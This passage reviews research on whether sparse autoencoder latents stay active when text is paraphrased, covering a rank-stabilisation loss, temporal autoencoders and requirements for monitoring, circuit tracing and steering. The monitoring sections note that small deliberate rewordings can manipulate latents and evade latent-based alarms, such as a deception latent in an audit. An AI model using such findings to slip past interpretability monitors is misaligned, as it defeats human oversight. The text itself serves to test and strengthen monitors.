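Huang and colleagues' test of a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B is more convincing because it counts only latents that were active on the original text. The drop rate was 61.8% for the latents closest to their thresholds and 1.5% for those farthest away. Over all 9,174 cases it was about 24%, close to the losses Karne found with English paraphrases. In the half of the cases with the smallest margins above threshold, the margin fell by about 0.4 on average, regardless of its starting value, so latents with margins below 0.4 were most at risk. Each latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder has its own threshold, so these losses can't come from competition between latents.

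A small margin doesn't show that the meaning was still there when the latent dropped out, because a form latent also falls below the cutoff when a paraphrase removes its trigger. In a sample of 49 rare latents that left the top 128, the median rank on the paraphrase was still fairly high, at 158 out of 12,288, which suggests that the paraphrases kept some of the evidence that activates these latents. But Huang and colleagues leave open whether the lost latents represented concepts that people would recognise, and they didn't run probes to test this.

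The share of near-cutoff texts also predicts retention poorly. With a width of 12,288 and *k* at 128, training on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000 reduced that share from 66.5% to 54.0%. If crowding were the main reason latents drop out, retention should have improved, but it fell from 0.793 to 0.585. Training length therefore had a larger effect than the active budget, and crowding doesn't explain that effect.

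### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues then tried to prevent the losses by adding a term to the training loss, which they call pairwise rank stabilisation. It takes the latents that are active on an original and penalises them if they score too low on its paraphrase. The comparison is with the *R* latents ranked just below the paraphrase's cutoff, the set *H*. If $a_j(x')$ is the score of latent *j* on the paraphrase, a smooth average of the scores in *H* is

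$$B = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j\in H} e^{a_j(x')/\tau}\Big).$$

The added loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in S}\,\max\big\{0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B)\big\},$$

where *S* is the set of latents active on the original. A latent incurs no penalty if its score on the paraphrase is at least γ above *B*. In the main version, γ is 0.01, *R* is 8, τ is 1 and the weight λ is 0.004.

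A latent can still drop out without incurring a penalty. In the example above, with *R* = 2, the two latents just below the paraphrase's cutoff are politicians (1.02) and cities (0.25), so *B* is about 0.71. The politicians latent is well above 0.71, so it incurs no penalty even though it has dropped out. With thousands of latents, the scores below the cutoff are much closer together, so this gap should be small. The term mainly raises the scores of latents that have fallen far below the cutoff.

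The table compares it with other additions to the loss, using five seeds for each.

| Added to the loss | What it encourages | Retention of rare latents | Change in points | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.585 | | 0.880 |
| Rank stabilisation | the original's latents score above those just below the paraphrase's cutoff | 0.707 | +12.3 | 0.888 |
| Paraphrase consistency | both texts have the same active set | 0.655 | +7.1 | 0.886 |
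| LSE boundary | the cutoff is clear of a band of scores below it | 0.586 | +0.2 | 0.888 |
| Rare-band margin | rare latents are clear of that band | 0.562 | −2.3 | 0.819 |
| Contrastive alignment | the two texts have similar representations | 0.505 | −8.0 | 0.881 |
| Global margin | a wide gap at the cutoff on every text | 0.428 | −15.6 | 3.584 |

Rank stabilisation gave the largest gain and barely affected reconstruction. Huang and colleagues chose λ and *R* using the same texts, which favours their method, but all 16 combinations they tried improved retention by at least 4.9 points. On the 1,712 pairs they hadn't used to make any choices, retention rose 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555.

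The results are also evidence against crowding at the cutoff as the cause. The global margin term halved the share of near-cutoff texts, but retention got worse. That term also quadrupled the reconstruction error and left about a quarter of the latents permanently inactive, so it may not be a fair test. Rank stabilisation improved retention without reducing the crowding.

The method helped much less in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, retention was already 0.929 and rose by 1.7 points. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.647 and fell by 0.8 points, which is within the noise. Gemma had plenty of room for improvement, so the method doesn't reliably fix the problem. Huang and colleagues suggest the method can help less where fewer texts are near the cutoff.

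### Does the gain depend on the meaning?

A latent can pass more paraphrase tests just by being active on more texts. Rank stabilisation does not prevent this, because the added loss uses no unrelated texts. However, Huang and colleagues measured how often rare latents were active on a paraphrase of a different passage.

| | Ordinary training | Rank stabilisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on the right paraphrase | 0.690 | 0.755 | +0.065 |
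| Active on a mismatched paraphrase | 0.452 | 0.507 | +0.055 |
| Gap | 0.238 | 0.248 | +0.010 |

Most of the gain also appeared on paraphrases of the wrong passage, so the method seems to have mainly made latents more active in general. Huang and colleagues say false positives on unrelated text stay low, but these latents were active on about half of the mismatched paraphrases.

The method looks better after correcting for base rates, because a latent that is often active anyway has less room to improve. The corrected score rises from 0.43 to 0.50. The mismatched rates have standard errors of 0.028 and 0.017, so the true increase on mismatched paraphrases could be smaller or larger. Still, the extra false alarms are a problem for someone using a latent as an alarm. A natural next step would be to add mismatched paraphrases to the loss and penalize latents that activate on them.

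In all these results, both the added training loss and the evaluation use activation vectors averaged over a passage. People usually read latents at single tokens, and we don't know whether latents would drop out there in the way rank stabilisation corrects, or whether it would improve retention.

The baseline is also uncertain. The main comparison gives 0.585 for ordinary training on 10 million tokens, but an appendix table gives 0.454. Both describe five autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and the same share of near-cutoff texts, and Huang and colleagues say they used the same evaluation procedure. The 13-point difference is larger than the gain from rank stabilisation. The global margin term scores almost the same in both tables (0.428 and 0.424), so it lowers the score by either 15.6 or 3.0 points, depending on the baseline. There may have been two evaluations, because the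 appendix mentions three paraphrases per text in one place and two in another. The held-out gain of 8.8 points is the safest estimate because it compares both methods on the same large set of texts.

The retention rate may also be based on a small number of latents. Huang and colleagues say that a text has 131 rare active latents on average, which can't be true of one averaged vector when *k* is 128. The figure makes more sense as the number of different rare latents active on any of the texts, with about seven cases each. If so, the rate covers only 5% of the autoencoder's 2,599 rare latents. It also leaves out latents active on less than 0.5% of activation vectors, which make up almost three-quarters of the latents that are ever active.

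### Why another study found the opposite

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, latents became more reliable as more of them were active at once and less reliable as autoencoders became wider. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that retention fell as more latents were active and hardly changed with width. The type of autoencoder can't fully explain this difference, because the sensitivity study included TopK autoencoders and found the same general trends.

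The choice of starting texts could explain why the active budget had opposite effects in the two studies. The sensitivity study started mainly from each latent's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted any text on which a latent was active. Suppose five latents score 6, 5, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 on a text, and a rewording lowers every score by 2.5. Increasing the active budget lowers the score a latent needs to be active, say from 3 to 1.

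| | Cutoff of 3 | Cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the original | 2 latents | 5 latents |
| Still active after rewording | 1 latent | 2 latents |
| Retention of all active latents | 50% | 40% |
| Retention of the two strongest | 50% | 100% |

With the lower cutoff, strong latents can lose more activation before they count as off, but the average also includes weak latents that easily fall below the cutoff. Both studies' results could therefore hold for the same autoencoder. Researchers could check this by reporting retention separately for latents with strong and weak starting activations.

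The two studies also used different kinds of latents and texts. In the sensitivity study's largest autoencoders, about 100 of a million latents are active on a token, so the average latent is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Huang and colleagues' "rare" latents are active at least 50 times as often as that. The sensitivity study also excluded latents that often failed on their own shortened examples. Its new texts could repeat the word that activates a latent, whereas a paraphrase may replace that word.

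The results for width may differ because the studies tested different ranges, and because of absorption. The sensitivity study compared widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 in one collection of autoencoders and from 65,000 to a million in another, while Huang and colleagues' main experiment stopped at 12,288. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 9B with *k* fixed at 64, retention fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, which would produce both of the sensitivity study's trends. But neither study measured how many of its losses absorption caused.

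Lowering the active budget is therefore a risky way to make latents more reliable. It increases absorption, and a budget that is too low can also make latents mix features that tend to occur together or apart. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this on artificial data with an average of 11 features present at a time. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents mixed features in every latent, yet had a lower reconstruction error than a correct dictionary with the same limit (2.73 against 4.88). With 18 active latents, many latents were still correct. Someone who needs a reliable latent could instead keep the larger budget and rely only on strong activations, or read the latent's score directly to see when it narrowly missed being active.

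## Which latents should be required to be invariant?

A latent for politicians should stay active when a text is paraphrased, and a latent for the prefix "ex-" should turn off if the paraphrase removes the prefix, but many latents are harder to classify. Invariance could be required of every latent an explanation relies on, only of latents whose labels describe meaning, or only of latents in a part of the dictionary set aside for meaning. Arguably, a latent should also be allowed to change whenever the language model itself treats two wordings differently. Each option suits some uses better than others, so the requirement should depend mainly on how the latent will be used.

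### Every latent

The general requirement is older than its application to sparse autoencoders. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They studied methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. If an explanation is valid for one input, they reasoned, it should hold for inputs close by, and people can only use it to predict the model's behavior if it doesn't change abruptly. With $e(x)$ for the explanation of input *x*, they measured instability by the largest value of

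$$\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

over inputs *x′* near *x*. In one test, they searched for a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanation changed a lot.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness must be a fundamental consideration for latents too, because it reflects how faithful their labels are. They found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a text can usually manipulate the concepts an autoencoder shows, with little effect on the language model's own activations. This is a serious problem for audits. Suppose an auditor reports that a latent for deception was active on a model's answer, and a colleague tries to confirm it with a slightly different prompt. If the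 latent is inactive this time, they can't tell whether the finding was wrong or the latent was fragile.

But an explanation can be reproducible even if its latents depend on wording. If the explanation is that the model registered the prefix "ex-", the colleague can confirm it on other texts with that prefix, and should expect the latent to be inactive on "former". Requiring every latent to keep the same activation across paraphrases would also make reconstruction worse, as the lower bound on shared reconstructions showed.

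The formula also needs a distance between inputs. Images can be compared pixel by pixel, but counting changed words in text would put "The senator resigned" closer to "The senator never resigned" than to most of its paraphrases. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences in text matter, and these vary from latent to latent.

### Latents whose labels describe meaning

If a label is a prediction about when a latent will be active, we can require just that the prediction be correct. An advantage of this rule is that it also sets a standard for form latents. A latent labelled "passive voice" should stay active when the topic changes from elections to baking, as long as the sentence is still passive.

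Some latents should change with the input instead of staying the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, illustrate this with a heart recording. If the recording is shifted in time, a good classifier gives the same diagnosis. A list of the training examples that most influenced the diagnosis should also stay the same (invariance), while a map of the important moments should shift with the recording (equivariance). Similarly, if a paraphrase moves the word "secretary" from the start of a sentence to the end, a latent for that word should activate at the new position. A test that reads only one fixed position would wrongly count the latent's activation as lost.

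The weakness of the rule is that anyone can make a failed latent pass by rewriting its label. Suppose a latent labelled "politicians" is active on 60% of texts about politicians, and nearly all of the texts it is active on are news reports. It might pass if it were relabelled "politicians in news reports". The new label is more accurate, but someone using the latent to monitor for politicians would still miss 40% of the texts. The result also depends on who writes the labels, as Karne's comparison of Claude's and Gemini's labels showed. Researchers should therefore commit to a label before testing the latent. Where a label could describe either a word or an idea, the two-by-two test can show which is right.

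### A reserved part of the dictionary

Researchers can also assign the requirement during training, before any latent has a label. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* describes an autoencoder in which a fifth of the latents are "high-level" and the rest "low-level". The idea is that topic and intent usually persist over many tokens, while grammar and word choice change from one token to the next. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a latent for plant biology could be active throughout, while a latent for plural nouns could be active only on words such as "plants".

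As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the high-level latents must reconstruct each activation vector on their own, and all the latents must then reconstruct it together. This leaves the low-level latents to supply the remaining detail. A further term in the loss applies only to the high-level latents. Take a batch of *N* tokens, each with the token just before it. Write $z_i$ for the high-level activations at token *i*, $z_i^-$ for those at the token before, and *s* for cosine similarity. The term is

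$$-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\,s(z_i,\,z_i^-)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(z_i,\,z_j^-)}},$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. It is low when a token's high-level activations are more similar to those of its own neighbor than to those of tokens elsewhere in the batch.

The comparison with the rest of the batch stops the high-level latents from staying constant. With ten pairs, the expression would equal log 10 (about 2.30) if every token had identical high-level activations. It would equal log(1 + 9/*e*) (about 1.46) if each token matched its neighbor perfectly and shared no active latents with the other pairs.

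The researchers trained these autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active at a time. They then trained probes to predict three things from the latents at each token of a set of exam questions:

- **a semantic label:** the subject of the question, such as European history
- **a contextual label:** which question the token came from
- **a syntactic label:** the token's part of speech

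The temporal autoencoders clearly outperformed Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders on the semantic and contextual labels, and did about as well on the syntactic one. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and other web text.

The division between the two parts was only partly successful. Probes predicted the semantic and contextual labels better from the high-level latents, but they predicted part of speech equally well from both parts. A high-level latent may therefore still respond to grammar. The researchers also varied the design on Pythia-160M, and the table shows how each variation changed the accuracy of probes that used five latents.

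| Variation | Semantic | Contextual | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the latents are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents are high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| The comparison is with a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Neighbors must be similar, with no comparison to other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

A larger high-level part made context easier to recover and grammar harder, so the size of the reserved part involves a trade-off.

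The main objection is that consistency across neighboring tokens differs from consistency across paraphrases. Neighboring tokens come from the same text, so they share its style, its alphabet and its author's habits. One temporal latent, labeled "legal and formal language", could be active throughout a contract but inactive on an informal paraphrase of it. Conversely, a latent for meaning need not be active on neighboring tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts in ordinary autoencoders often activate at scattered positions. Persistence can also be misleading. When the researchers joined several unrelated texts, some temporal latents stayed active after the subject changed, possibly because the language model itself retained the earlier context.

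Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The temporal autoencoder they tested had the best overall rate of detecting backtracking in the original reasoning passages, which contained words typical of backtracking, but it was one of two autoencoders that rarely detected backtracking without those words. Consistency across tokens evidently did not make its latents independent of vocabulary.

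Wang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder called Cross-Chunk, which takes the average activation of one passage and predicts that of a neighboring passage. They tested how well it could rank candidates to find another passage from the same document, using pairs that shared few words (a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1 between their sets of words). The right passage was in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder. This is closer to a paraphrase test because the wording differs, but neighboring passages usually share a topic without making the same claims. The ranking also used all the latents together, so the result doesn't show that any particular latent is invariant.

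A more direct approach would be for the loss to compare paraphrases instead of neighboring tokens, again only for the high-level latents. Rank stabilisation already trains on paraphrases, but it covers all active latents and includes no unrelated texts. The more direct approach might not work, because when Huang and colleagues tried a contrastive loss on paraphrases, it lowered the retention of rare latents.

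### Whatever the model itself represents

Latents are supposed to describe a language model, and the model may treat two wordings differently even if a person considers them equivalent. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed that an explanation should match the model's sensitivity to changes in the input. They added a constant to the input data without affecting the model, but several saliency methods still gave misleading explanations.

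By the same standard, an explanation should change when the model's reasoning does. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends two nearly identical inputs, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, down different branches. The tree may then use completely different information about each input, in which case correct explanations of the two results have to differ.

A paraphrase can change what a language model should predict next. In one example from Huang and colleagues, "You have to give President Barack Obama credit for" becomes "One must acknowledge President Barack Obama for". The original is conversational and hints that the praise is reluctant, while the paraphrase is formal and loses most of that hint. A model should therefore give more probability to a later "but" in the original and to a more ceremonial continuation in the paraphrase. Latents for tone, emphasis or implication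 should differ between the two, even though both sentences praise the same person.

Some evidence suggests that latents follow the model's distinctions more than people's. Bolik and colleagues compared words within categories such as birds. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but these ratings were essentially unrelated to the overlap between the latents active for "bird" and those active for each kind of bird. That overlap tracked the similarity between the model's activation vectors more closely, though far from perfectly. The study used single words in a fixed sentence, so the result may not extend to paraphrases. It also doesn't establish what we should require of latents.

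The danger of this view is that it can excuse any loss. Two texts almost surely produce different vectors, so someone could always blame the model when a latent turns off. A fair test has to ask whether the latents changed more than the model did. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes measuring the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model's behavior or internal representation. With *h* for the activation vector and *f* for the latent activations, a simple version for latents would be

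$$R = \frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \,/\, \lVert f(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \,/\, \lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

If a paraphrase changes the vector by 10% and the latents by 12%, *R* is 1.2, and the autoencoder reflects the model fairly closely. If the latents change by 60%, *R* is 6, and the autoencoder greatly exaggerates the difference. The changes that Li and colleagues found would presumably give a high *R*, because they barely affected the model's activations. They are therefore failures even if the latents only need to be faithful to the model. For a single latent, a probe is more informative than *R*, because a large change in the vector may have nothing to do with the concept.

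A faithful explanation may still be hard to use if it changes with every rewording. *ExSum* concedes that erratic behavior makes general patterns harder to identify, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness as inevitable when the model isn't robust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest choosing between them based on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want an exact account of everything that influenced an output, including unstable influences. But understanding what the model generally relies on requires finding the stable influences, so an explanation for that purpose may have to be more robust than the model.

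### When a latent ignores too much

A unit can also fail by staying the same when something important changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this problem in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that they could run backwards, from its final internal values to an image. Only some of these values affected the class probabilities. The researchers combined those values from one image with the remaining values from another, and ran the classifier backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 classes.

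*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that alter the right answer. Changing only 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size will still answer 3. Another classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

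Training latents to be invariant to loose paraphrases could erase distinctions they should keep. For example, if a training set pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube", training a latent for completed purchases to stay active on both would make it respond the same way whether or not the purchase happened. The latent would then do well on any paraphrase test that contains the same kind of mistake.

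Better filtering can reduce the problem but probably can't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A paraphrase filter that suited every latent would similarly have to recognise every distinction that any latent should make. Training and testing therefore need texts with similar wording but different meanings, such as the earlier sentence about the ex-secretary of a chess club.

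### Monitoring for a known concept

Latents used for monitoring should meet the strictest invariance requirement, because the person monitoring a model doesn't control how anyone words a text. Peng and colleagues note that unreliable latents directly harm monitoring. They review an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers that used latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, outperformed the autoencoder. Someone who wants to monitor a model with a latent should first check that it does better than a probe on the model's activations.

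A latent used as an alarm needs a low false positive rate as well as high retention. Suppose 100 of a million messages involve fraud, and a latent is active on 95% of these, however they are worded, and on 1% of the others. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Perfect retention would catch five more fraudulent messages, while halving the false positive rate would prevent about 5,000 false alarms.

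The test should include ordinary paraphrases, rewordings designed to avoid detection, and texts that use a concept's typical words without expressing the concept. Li and colleagues' result shows why the rewordings designed to avoid detection matter, since an average over ordinary paraphrases doesn't measure how easily someone could evade the alarm on purpose. A report should give the detection rate for each group at a cutoff fixed in advance, the number of false alarms per million real messages, and a probe's results on the same texts.

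### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce some behavior of a model. Here a latent has to be faithful to the model, and many useful latents will depend on form. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Right after the first line, a latent for words rhyming with "it" was already active, as was one for "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and further experiments that intervened on the model confirmed it. (The method was a close relative of a sparse autoencoder.)

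If someone reworded the first line to end in "had to eat", the latent for rhymes with "it" should turn off. If it stayed active, it could hardly explain the choice of rhyme. Requiring all latents to be invariant to paraphrase would exclude a latent that is essential to explaining that choice.

A change of latents can also reflect a change in how the model computes its answer. When the model computed 36 + 59, one latent represented a units digit of 5 and another represented adding roughly 40 and roughly 50, and together they led to 95. If different latents became active for "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" and the answer depended on them, the model would have two ways of doing the same sum, and an explanation with the same latents for both would be wrong.

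The test is therefore to switch off the latents under each wording and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The report should state which wordings the circuit was tested on, how often the same latents had the same effect, and how often the behavior continued without them.

### Steering

Steering usually means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, so the latent doesn't need to be active on the prompt. Its retention rate matters only if someone steers the model selectively, when the latent is active. Usually, steering needs to have the same effect when the prompt is reworded.

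Latents that represent something broader than a token seem to steer better. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 latents at several strengths, and a language model graded each output for coherence and for how strongly it contained the concept. The high-level temporal latents achieved better combinations of coherence and concept strength than latents from Matryoshka autoencoders. In a medical example at high strength, the temporal latent still produced a readable case report, while the Matryoshka latent produced a long string of repeated digits. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because one of the Matryoshka autoencoders had narrower labels, which were harder for its outputs to satisfy.

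When Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 latents from each autoencoder, Mean-Chunk had the highest average score. They kept each latent's best score over several steering strengths, so their result may overstate how well a latent works at a fixed strength. In the 500-concept evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, prompting and finetuning both did better than steering with latents.

A form latent can be the right choice for steering if the aim is, say, a more formal style. Whatever the latent represents, researchers should choose the steering strength before testing the latent on several wordings of each prompt. They should report how large the intended effect is, how much it varies between wordings, how much coherence the output loses, and what happens when they ask the model for the same change instead.

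### Discovering unknown patterns

Peng and colleagues think latents are most useful when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. A researcher might have thousands of news headlines and want to know what makes people click on them. Latents provide a long list of candidate concepts. The researcher picks out those that predict clicks, then labels the headlines directly for each chosen concept. The final result depends on these direct labels, so it doesn't matter much if the latent missed some cases.

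Requiring paraphrase invariance here could remove what the researcher hopes to find. Peng and colleagues mention a comparison of two OLMo 2 models in which latents revealed that the larger model was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. A paraphrase in modern spelling would turn such a latent off.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* has an example with more practical importance. The researchers took a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses and looked for latents that were more active on the rejected ones. Some described crime or violence, as expected. Others, with labels such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", seemed irrelevant but turned out to reflect length, since rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. When one response was harmful and the other merely unhelpful,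 people tended to choose the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. A model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short, unhelpful answers. Someone who had kept only paraphrase-invariant latents could have missed this.

Unreliable latents can still hide a pattern. Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of rejected responses and 10% of chosen ones, but its latent detects only half the cases. The latent is then active on 10% and 5%, so the difference is half as large and easier to overlook among thousands of latents. If the latent detects the concept more often in long responses than in short ones, its activation rates could also differ between rejected and chosen responses when the concept is equally common in both.

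Researchers should label a fresh sample of texts directly and check whether a simpler property, such as length, explains the result. They should report how many latents they searched and how large the difference is in the directly labeled sample. If they find no pattern, they should also report how often the relevant latents miss known examples, so that readers can tell whether the pattern is absent or the latents failed to detect it.
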